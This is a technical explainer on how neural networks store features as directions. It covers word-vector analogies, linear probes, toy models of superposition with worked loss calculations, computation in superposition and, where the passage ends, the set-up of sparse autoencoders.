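# Linear representations, superposition, and when neural networks should store information nonlinearly

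## What it means to store a feature as a direction

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by computing long lists of numbers. Training determines what the intermediate numbers represent, so interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. Much of their research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that a network stores the features of its input, such as "this text is in French", as directions in the space of those lists. Where the hypothesis holds, anyone who knows a feature's direction can usually measure the feature with a single weighted sum of the numbers. Where it fails, the numbers may still contain the information in a nonlinear form that a search for directions will miss.

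### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. Without the nonlinear function, stacked layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0.

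The numbers that a layer produces for one input form its activation vector. A layer of 500 neurons produces 500 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional activation space. Bau (2024) points out in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that in a plain network, where each layer feeds only the next, all information that reaches later layers must pass through this vector. That makes it the natural place to look for features.

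Language models such as GPT-3 are transformers, which are structured a little differently. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running activation vector for each one, called the residual stream. Its attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, and its MLP layers consist of neurons like those above. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it through weighted sums and adds its result back in, so at any point the stream equals the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have written. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but the neurons writing to it can still far outnumber its dimensions. One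 MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model there are about 100 upstream neurons for every dimension available to carry their results.

### The formula, and what is linear about it

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis the form in which most researchers now use it. In a linear representation each feature has a fixed direction W, which is itself a list of numbers as long as the activation vector. If the features have the values x₁, x₂ and so on for a given input, the activation vector is

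x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

A layer with two neurons could store the feature "this text is in French" as the direction W₁ = (2, 1) and the feature "this text is a question" as the direction W₂ = (−1, 2). If an input has feature values x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the layer produces 3·(2, 1) + 1·(−1, 2) = (5, 5). We can recover the French value by multiplying (5, 5) by W₁ entry by entry, adding the results (10 + 5 = 15), and dividing by the squared length of W₁, which is 5. This gives 3, the original value of x₁. The same steps with W₂ give 1, the value of x₂.

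Neither neuron in this example represents a single feature. The first holds 2x₁ − x₂ and the second holds x₁ + 2x₂, so recovering "French" requires both. Sometimes a feature does line up with a single neuron. We have reason to expect this in layers that apply ReLU, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own directions special. The residual stream has no such special directions. If we rotated the whole stream, and rotated the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before.

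"Linear" here describes the step from features to activations. The features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, as Elhage and colleagues stress. Suppose the input is a pair of switches, a and b, each 0 or 1, and the feature is "exactly one switch is on". No weighted sum of a and b gives this, because both weights must be 1 to get the cases with one switch on right, and then the sum is 2 when both are on. Two ReLU neurons can compute it, since ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is 1 when the switches differ and 0 when they agree. The next layer can then write that result along some direction W, so the feature is stored linearly even though computing it took a nonlinear function.

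Linear storage also differs from linear readout, which means recovering a feature's value by a weighted sum of the activations. The French example had both, but either can occur without the other.

If the same two neurons also store a third feature, with its own direction, the formula still holds, so the storage is still linear. But a weighted sum that recovers the third feature exactly must be unaffected by the other two, and in two dimensions a weighted sum can be unaffected by two different directions only if its weights are all zero. The readout therefore picks up false signals from the other features. This problem arises in superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions.

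A quantity can be linearly readable without being stored along a single direction. Suppose a layer stores x as the pair (x, x²). As x goes from 1 to 2 to 3, the activation vector moves along a curve through (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), but a linear readout with weights (1, 0) still recovers x exactly. This could also fairly be described as a linear code for two features, x and x², each with its own direction. As Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

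### Kings, queens and word vectors

The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, a simpler technology than today's language models. A program gives each word a list of, say, 300 numbers, and adjusts the lists until they predict which words appear near each other. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) publicised the surprising finding that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word vector is the one for "queen". A linear code would explain this. If "king" is roughly a royalty direction plus a male direction, subtracting "man" removes the male part and adding "woman" puts a female part in its place.

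*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) explains why such offsets should carry meaning, at least for its own method of making word vectors, which was designed with linear structure in mind. The method starts from counts of how often words occur near each other in a large body of text. "Solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam"; for "gas" the ratio is only 0.085, and for "water", which goes with both, it is 1.36. In the paper's derivation, the dot product of a word's vector with a context word's vector should equal the logarithm of the probability that the context word appears near the first word. Subtracting the equation for "steam" from the one for "ice" shows that the offset "ice" minus "steam" should have a dot product of about 2.2 with "solid", −2.5 with "gas" and 0.3 with "water". The offset therefore works as a direction running from gas to solid. Because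 GloVe's linearity is partly a design choice, it is weaker evidence about what networks learn without that design.

The accuracy of this arithmetic depends heavily on which relations are tested. Mikolov and colleagues wrote a test of 19,544 questions of the form "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", and Pennington and colleagues scored 75% on it. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) suspected that the choice of questions inflated the scores, since pairs of capitals and countries made up more than half of the questions about meaning. They built a larger test, BATS, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. They also trained new GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4% on the old test and 28.5% on BATS.

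Accuracy on individual relations varied widely around the average. With a second set of vectors, built from co-occurrence counts, Gladkova and colleagues got 77% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 0% on animals and their shelters (fox, den) and on nouns and their "-less" forms (life, lifeless). They left open whether the vectors lack these relations or encode them in a form that adding and subtracting vectors cannot recover.

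Even the analogies that the arithmetic solves are weaker evidence than they seem. The standard procedure bars the words in the question from being the answer, and Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested what happens without this rule. In 93% of cases, the nearest word to the result was the one the arithmetic had started from, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" would typically give "king". Linzen also tried ignoring the offset and returning the starting word's nearest neighbour. This got 70% of the plurals right, because words like "banana" and "bananas" are close together anyway. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45% right.

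Despite these problems, there is evidence that the directions are real. The proper arithmetic beat Linzen's baselines in every category, though sometimes narrowly. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) used two better-designed measures and found that several popular sets of word vectors do encode regular relations. The word-vector evidence therefore supports linear storage for some relations but gives little reason to expect it for all of them.

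### What counts as a feature

It is easier to give examples of features, such as "French" or "royal", than to define the term. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were not fully satisfied with any of them. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature, which gives "cat plus car" the same standing as "cat", even though it looks like a mixture of two features. Another requires a feature to be a concept humans understand, but a protein-folding network such as AlphaFold may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described, and it would be odd not to call that a feature.

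They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. A curve is a feature under this definition because vision networks repeatedly develop neurons that respond to curves. They admitted that the definition is slightly circular. It also presupposes that a big enough network would give each property its own neuron, which is close to what the linear hypothesis is supposed to establish. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature more loosely, as any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside the network. This avoids the circularity but makes features depend on what researchers happen to look for.

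### Why a network might favour directions

Elhage and colleagues did not think it was a coincidence that researchers had found so many features stored as directions. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and they gave three reasons why linear storage suits this kind of computation.

One reason to expect linear representations is that the obvious way to detect a feature produces them. A neuron's weights act as a template, and the better the input matches the template, the larger the neuron's output. The degree of match is therefore represented linearly, as distance along that neuron's direction.

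Linearly stored features are also easier for the next layer to read. Each neuron in that layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature and use it to raise or lower its output in a single step. In the example above, a neuron with the weights (0.4, 0.2) that receives (5, 5) computes 3, the French value. A feature stored nonlinearly needs at least one more layer to decode it first.

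The last reason, which they offer more tentatively, is that storing features as directions may help a network apply what it has learned to unfamiliar inputs. They credit the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio as the main advocate of this view. If training on news articles has adjusted the later weights to respond to the French direction, those weights will also respond to French in a recipe, because the same direction represents it there. This holds even if the recipe's activation vector as a whole lies far from that of any news article. If each region of activation space had its own local meaning instead, the network would need training examples from every region.

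These arguments show why linear storage is efficient for a network built from weighted sums, but they allow exceptions. The argument about reading applies only when the next layer needs the value immediately, because a network with spare layers can use them to decode the value first. Elhage and colleagues built a working nonlinear code, and they described the claim that such codes are generally inefficient as only an "intuition".

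### Probes and interventions

To find out how a trained network stores a feature, researchers most often start with a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, introduced the term. To probe for French, for example, researchers run the network on many texts, some French and some not, and save the activation vector h from one layer for each text. Then, without changing the network, they train a separate classifier of the form g(Wh + b), where W is a set of weights, b is a constant and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe can tell French from other languages on texts it wasn't trained on, the layer contains that information in a form that a weighted sum of its activations can extract.

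Linear probes of language models are often most accurate around the middle layers. According to Lee and colleagues, studies of sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness all found this pattern. Nobody has fully explained it, and the mathematical results that predict linear structure don't account for it because they apply to the final layer.

A failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be stored in another form. A successful probe is even easier to overinterpret. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the shortcomings of such methods. The main one is that a probe shows what someone *could* extract from the activations, which the network may not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a layer can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later part of the network uses.

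An experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used a synthetic dataset containing a property that varied at random and was therefore useless for the network's task. Probes of every size tested still recovered the property considerably above chance. Networks with smaller activation vectors stored less of this useless information but did their main task just as well, which suggests that a network with spare capacity will store a good deal of information it does not need.

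To show that a network uses a direction, one has to intervene by changing the activation vector while the network is running and checking whether the output changes as predicted. At the final layer of a language model, the prediction follows from simple algebra, which Lee and colleagues set out. The model scores each word by taking the dot product of that word's output vector with the activation vector. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" as the next word are the dot product of the activation vector with v, where v is the output vector of "queen" minus that of "king". Adding α times v to the activation vector raises the log-odds by α times the squared length of v. If that squared length is 2 and α is 0.5, the log-odds rise by 1, which multiplies the odds of "queen" over "king" by about 2.7.

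That effect follows from arithmetic, but whether such a shift changes only gender is an empirical question. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch tested this in 2024 on the language model Llama 2. They found that adding a concept's direction changed that concept in the output but not others that can vary independently of it, such as whether the text is in English or French. In earlier layers, arithmetic doesn't guarantee the effect because the computation between those layers and the output is nonlinear, so a successful intervention there is more informative. Lee and colleagues recommend distinguishing the claim that a linearly readable feature has formed in a layer, which probes can show, from the claim that the network uses it, which requires an intervention to show.

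### The strong and the weak version

The claim that networks represent features as directions does not specify how many features it covers. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong version, in which they represent all of them, or the vast majority, that way.

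The difference matters for checking what an AI system is doing, because Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features might one day give people confidence that it will never, for example, deliberately deceive them. A list of directions would omit any features the model stores in another form, and these may include the ones relevant to deception.

Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, and warned that more examples of linear features do little to close the gap, because researchers with tools for finding directions will find directions. Smith also raised the possibility that networks can do some things without storing a corresponding feature, either linearly or nonlinearly. For example, a chess program may move its knights correctly without anything in its activations that represents the rule about knights; the rule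 may exist only in how the calculation runs. Smith took this idea of "tacit" representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

In a later review of the essay, Smith called its title too cautious and preferred "is wrong" to "could be wrong". Smith thought the field had largely moved away from the strong version by then. The weak version is safer, partly because it is so hard to refute. If someone finds a nonlinear feature, its defenders can always reply that they only claimed some features are linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to be about one feature, in one layer of one model, on one set of inputs.

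## Five features in two dimensions: the toy model of superposition

Interference is the false signal that a weighted sum picks up in superposition. A network that accepts some interference has room for more features. Elhage and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would produce networks that do this, using toy models, which are simplified networks trained on artificial data. Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features, but experimenters choose the features in a toy model and can check what happens to each one.

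### The data, the model and the loss

The input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero, meaning the feature is absent, with probability S, the sparsity. Otherwise it is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues chose this design because they think most real features are rare (few words of text refer to Martin Luther King) and far outnumber a network's neurons. They also gave each feature an importance, since some features matter much more than others to a network's task.

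The model compresses the n feature values into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore all n:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i is the direction Wᵢ of feature i, so h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, which is a linear representation as defined earlier. Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped, and multiplying h by it gives the dot product of h with each feature's direction. The readout for feature i is therefore xᵢ times the squared length of Wᵢ, plus an interference term, xⱼ times Wᵢ·Wⱼ, for every other feature j. The bias b adds a constant to each readout before the final ReLU.

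Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error weighted by importance, the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs. As a control, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear version of the model, without the final ReLU. Both models store features linearly, so any difference between them comes from the readout.

### What training produces

In the best-known experiment, the model has five features of varying importance and two dimensions. When every feature is active on every input, the model learns to represent the two most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

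The linear model never superposes features. In a run with five dimensions and 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before, it stored only the five most important features, at right angles to one another. The ReLU model did the same when features were always active. As the features became sparser, it began to superpose the less important ones, and eventually the most important ones too. The pattern was much the same with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

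### Feature benefit against interference

Adapting earlier work on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues wrote the linear model's loss, up to scaling, as

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of Wᵢ. The first sum is what they call feature benefit: it shrinks as more features get a direction of full length. The second is the cost of interference.

With two equally important features and one dimension, each feature's direction is a single number, a or c. The loss is (1 − a²)² + (1 − c²)² + 2a²c², which rearranges to 1 + (1 − a² − c²)². This is at least 1, and the model can reach that minimum by storing one feature and ignoring the other (a = 1, c = 0). Storing both as an antipodal pair (a = 1, c = −1) gives a loss of 2. The linear model therefore gains nothing from superposition.

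To see what the ReLU changes, consider an input on which only one feature is active, with the value 1. The loss on such inputs is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

If two features' directions are more than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is negative, so when only one feature is active, it produces a negative readout for the other. The ReLU turns that into zero, which is the correct output for an absent feature, so negative interference adds no loss in this case. With no biases, the ReLU reduces the antipodal pair's loss from 2 to 0, while the loss from storing a single feature stays at 1.

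In the pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from two of the others and 144 degrees from the remaining two. If one feature has the value 1 and all directions have length 1, the two distant features get readouts of −0.81, which the ReLU sets to 0, but the two neighbours get 0.31. A negative bias can remove that as well. If we lengthen every direction until its squared length is 1.45 and set every bias to −0.45, the active feature's readout is 1 and its neighbours' readouts are 0. But the same feature at half strength then gets a readout of 0.28 instead of 0.5. In the trained pentagons, the biases were only slightly negative, and the directions were slightly longer to compensate.

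When several features are active together, they can cause errors that the ReLU cannot fix. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The model recovers any single active feature exactly. But if all three are active with equal values, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no active features. Features are active together less often when they are sparser. With five features at 80% sparsity, 39% of the inputs that contain any active feature contain at least two, and at 90% sparsity this falls to 20%.

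### The smallest case, worked by hand

We can calculate exactly when superposition helps in the case of two equally important features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, and an active feature's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

One option is to store both features with W = [1, −1] and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These are exactly right unless both features are active. If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two such random values is 1/6. There are two outputs, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected total squared error is 2 × 1/6 × p² = p²/3.

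The other option is to store only the first feature, with W = [1, 0], and use the bias to always output the second feature's average value, p/2. The first output is then always right, and the second has an expected squared error equal to the second feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

Superposition gives a lower loss than storing one feature when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which happens when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 with superposition and 0.031 with one stored feature. The relative advantage grows as features get rarer because the loss from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to p, while the loss from sharing is proportional to p².

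The exact threshold depends on the details. Shi and colleagues work through the same case with features that are either on or off, and get a threshold of 1/2 if the model outputs zero for the dropped feature and 1/3 if it outputs the average, as above.

They also show that a linear readout of this antipodal code can explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, because h = x₁ − x₂ varies equally with both features. A linear probe would therefore make both features look poorly represented, although a single ReLU recovers them almost perfectly when p is small.

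### A phase change, and the replications

The same calculation works if the features differ in importance. Let the first have importance 1 and the second importance I. Storing both gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, and dropping the second gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, superposition gives a lower loss only when p is below 0.16. If it is ten times as important, the threshold is again 0.16, but above that the model should drop the first feature instead.

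Elhage and colleagues mapped this whole range, varying the extra feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The map has three regions, in which the extra feature is dropped, superposed or given the dimension to itself. It closely resembles the map they got by calculating the loss of each of the three solutions and picking the lowest. In the calculated map, the best weights jump at a boundary from [1, 0] to [1, −1], with no intermediate values, because the loss of one solution falls below that of another. They call this jump a phase change, a term borrowed from physics.

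Researchers outside Anthropic reproduced many of these results before publication: Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research, Tom McGrath at DeepMind, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI. A coding error is therefore unlikely to explain them. Sachan also reported that the maps look quite different with other activation functions, so the boundaries depend partly on ReLU.

McGrath calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension without biases and found a solution missing from the original map. When both features are important and often active, the best weights can be close to W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. McGrath called this the "confused feature" solution because the model outputs the average of the two values for both features. For equally important features, its expected loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as the loss from storing one feature and always outputting the other's mean, so averaging makes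 up for the missing bias. McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly rather than jumping, which explains a blurry area in the map of trained models.

### Pentagons, tetrahedra and fractions of a dimension

To study the geometry more closely, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

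Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Each feature in an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

On average, this share stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities instead of falling smoothly as sparsity rose. The shares of individual features clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape.

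| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube-like shape with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A 30-dimensional layer can hold many of these shapes at right angles to one another. Features in different shapes do not interfere, which limits how much interference can build up when several features are active. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel each other would spread out over a sphere. If all stored features have directions of length 1 and there are no biases, minimising the loss on inputs with one active feature also amounts to spreading points over a sphere.

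Later work has analysed some of this more rigorously. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) analyses regular polygons with five to eight corners as critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. The shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, and *Spectral Superposition* (2026) finds that trained toy models come close to this limit. The same paper proves that at the limit the features must separate into groups, each spread evenly over its own part of the space.

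The neat geometry still depends on the set-up. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer than the rest, the pentagon first stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer, the other four collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the model dropped the rare one. They suspected that the geometry was "too elegant to be true" and at least partly peculiar to their model. In support of that suspicion, Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a different loss tends to put features into one large shared block, whereas the ReLU model forms small shapes.

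### More room in high dimensions

An m-dimensional space has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but if we allow small overlaps, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m. Two random unit vectors in a 1,000-dimensional space typically have a dot product of magnitude 1/√1000, or about 0.03. Large models therefore have far more room for superposition than the two-dimensional pictures suggest.

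Small overlaps still add up when many features are active. If ten features with random directions are active at full strength in that space, the typical false signal on an absent feature is about 0.1, and with 100 active features it is about 0.3. The number of directions that fit is therefore a poor estimate of how many features a layer can use at once.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active per input. In narrow layers, some features ended up with substantial vectors and the others with vectors near zero, even though all features had identical statistics. The number of features stored always exceeded the number of dimensions, and it rose with the layer's width until every feature was stored. The width needed to store them all grew roughly in proportion to the number of active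 features, apart from a logarithmic factor.

These results follow the same logic as the two-feature calculation. Dropping a feature adds an error roughly proportional to p, however wide the layer is, while storing it in superposition adds an error roughly proportional to p² that shrinks as the layer gets wider. In a narrow layer, interference is strong enough that dropping some features produces less total error than storing them all.

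Interference also makes a model easier to attack. Without superposition, only feature 1 affects the output for feature 1, but with it, many other features also affect that output slightly, so an attacker can change it by nudging many of them at once. Elhage and colleagues calculated the most damaging small changes to the input and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much this explains the adversarial examples that fool real networks, for which there are other plausible theories.

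### When features occur together

So far the features have been independent, but real features often occur together. For example, an image with fur is more likely to contain ears. When Elhage and colleagues trained models on features that always occurred together, the features ended up at right angles if there was room, side by side if there was less, and merged into a single direction if there was less still. Features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions. This arrangement causes no errors for them, because an antipodal pair produces errors only when both features are active.

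Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial features with real words. Their inputs recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. In the trained models, the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so "December" raised the readout for "Christmas". Because the two words often appear together, this interference tends to make the output more accurate. The models also placed related words in clusters and the months in a circle, rather than spreading them as far apart as possible.

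These arrangements were most prominent in narrow layers and in models trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by adding up the squared lengths of all the directions. The total is roughly the number of features when a ReLU filters out interference, because this requires directions of about full length, but exploiting correlations can reduce it to the number of dimensions. In a smaller test with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the ReLU model arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in antipodal pairs when it had between six and ten. The standard account of superposition, which treats interference only as noise to remove, therefore depends on the features being largely unrelated.

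### Why individual neurons sometimes matter

Like the residual stream, the hidden layer of the basic toy model has no special directions, because rotating all the feature directions together leaves WᵀW unchanged. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with a ReLU on each neuron does have a privileged basis, meaning its structure favors features that line up with individual neurons.

To test whether features do so, they added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and trained models with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron stored a single feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, meaning they responded to several features. Once each feature was active on at most 4% of inputs, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons can form ten pairs, which is enough to tell ten features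 apart.

But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are stored in two neurons, one in each, rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and a weighted sum can recover each one exactly.

This version of the toy model also had a weakness. The hidden ReLU did not help the model copy its input, so training tended to cancel its effect. For example, when the hidden layer had a bias, training made the bias positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing.

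### Computing absolute values with shared neurons

A better test uses a task that requires the hidden ReLU. Elhage and colleagues chose the absolute value, which turns −0.4 into 0.4 and leaves 0.4 unchanged. Two neurons can compute it exactly for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the trained model did essentially this.

They then trained models with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features without sharing. Active features took values between −1 and 1, and the input and output weights could now differ. When each feature was active on at least 30% of inputs, every neuron served a single feature. A few slightly polysemantic neurons appeared at 10%, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. The models still produced useful approximations of the absolute values. This suggests that superposition can support calculation as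 well as storage, although the experiment does not measure how much a network gains from it. Making features sparser also changes the task, so the losses at different sparsities are not comparable.

In one model, Elhage and colleagues traced how features shared neurons. Suppose a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and sends its result to A's output with weight 1/2 and B's with weight 2. If B is −1 and A is absent, the neuron produces 1/2. B's output correctly gets 1, and A's gets a false signal of only 1/4. If A is 1 and B is absent, the neuron produces 2. A's output correctly gets 1, but B's gets a false signal of 4. A second neuron strongly lowers B's output whenever A is positive, so the total becomes negative and the output ReLU sets it to zero. Together, the two neurons turn harmful positive interference into negative interference, which does little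 harm.

### When a lower loss was misleading

A later toy model shows how easy it is to mistake something else for computation in superposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a task called compressed computation, in which a network with 50 ReLU neurons has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. The network also has a residual stream of width 1,000, where each feature has a fixed random direction. The trained network achieved a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons. The researchers already suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

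Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the advantage. Because the random directions overlap slightly, the residual stream mixes the features. This adds an unintended term to the task, so the neurons have to fit ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a fixed grid of numbers describing the mixing. The network could lower its loss by fitting Mx instead of computing more ReLUs. The advantage grew with the size of M and disappeared when they removed M.

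Changing the loss produced a more convincing example. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, which eliminates M. When trained on squared error, the network still handled half the features and ignored the rest. When they trained it to minimise the fourth power of the error instead, it handled all 100 features about equally well.

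The exponent in the loss can determine whether a network does better by ignoring a feature or by sharing its dimensions between features. Suppose it can either reconstruct one feature perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so ignoring a feature gives the lower loss. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so sharing gives the lower loss with that exponent.

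In the network trained on fourth powers, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Shi and colleagues describe the test that most directly supports this account, in which experimenters moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons belonging to another. In every pair they tried, the second feature became the network's strongest output. Sharing neurons makes the network less accurate, with outputs on average only about 81% as large as they should be.

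The loss also determines whether superposition needs a ReLU. Suppose 100 feature directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 3.6 degrees apart, and the readout is linear. If one feature is active with value 1, its own readout is 1 and its two nearest neighbours' readouts are 0.998. The original loss penalises this heavily, because dozens of absent features appear to be present. A loss that checks only the active feature's value does not penalise the false readouts, as long as features appear one at a time. The finding that linear models do not use superposition thus holds for losses that also penalise errors on absent features. A network that goes on to use its features usually needs the absent ones to read close to zero.

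### What the toy models leave open

Elhage and colleagues claimed that superposition occurs in at least some neural networks, but wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition and the mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons to carry over, but were much less sure about the polygons and other shapes.

The toy models also cannot show that training favors linear storage over nonlinear storage. The first step of the basic model, h = Wx, is linear by design, so training could only choose which directions to use. The experiments do show that linear storage can hold many more features than dimensions when features are sparse and the readout includes a simple nonlinearity. A shortage of dimensions is therefore a weaker reason for a network to store features nonlinearly. Elhage and colleagues left open whether networks can use nonlinear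 codes effectively. They suggested testing this with networks that have several layers on either side of a very narrow one, so that training could find a nonlinear code.

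## Sparse autoencoders: what a dictionary of directions recovers and what it misses

Researchers know the features of a toy model, but they have to estimate those of a real language model from its activations. Since 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called a dictionary. The method assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. It produces a dictionary even when those assumptions are false, so getting one is not in itself evidence that they are true.

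### Encoder, penalty and decoder

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. They ran the models on text and saved the activation vectors, mainly from the residual stream, which has 512 dimensions in the smaller model. For each activation vector x, their autoencoder computes

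c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

The first line is the encoder, which takes the dot product of x with each row of M, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The rows of M are the dictionary's directions f₁, f₂ and so on. Researchers call the resulting numbers, c, latents. As in the toy model, a negative bias can keep a latent at zero when its direction picks up only weak interference. The second line is the decoder, which scales each direction by its latent and adds them up to give the reconstruction x̂. This is the formula for a linear representation, with learned directions in place of the model's unknown ones.

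Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty whose strength α the experimenters choose. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could reproduce the same vector in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the network could have reduced the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the latents.

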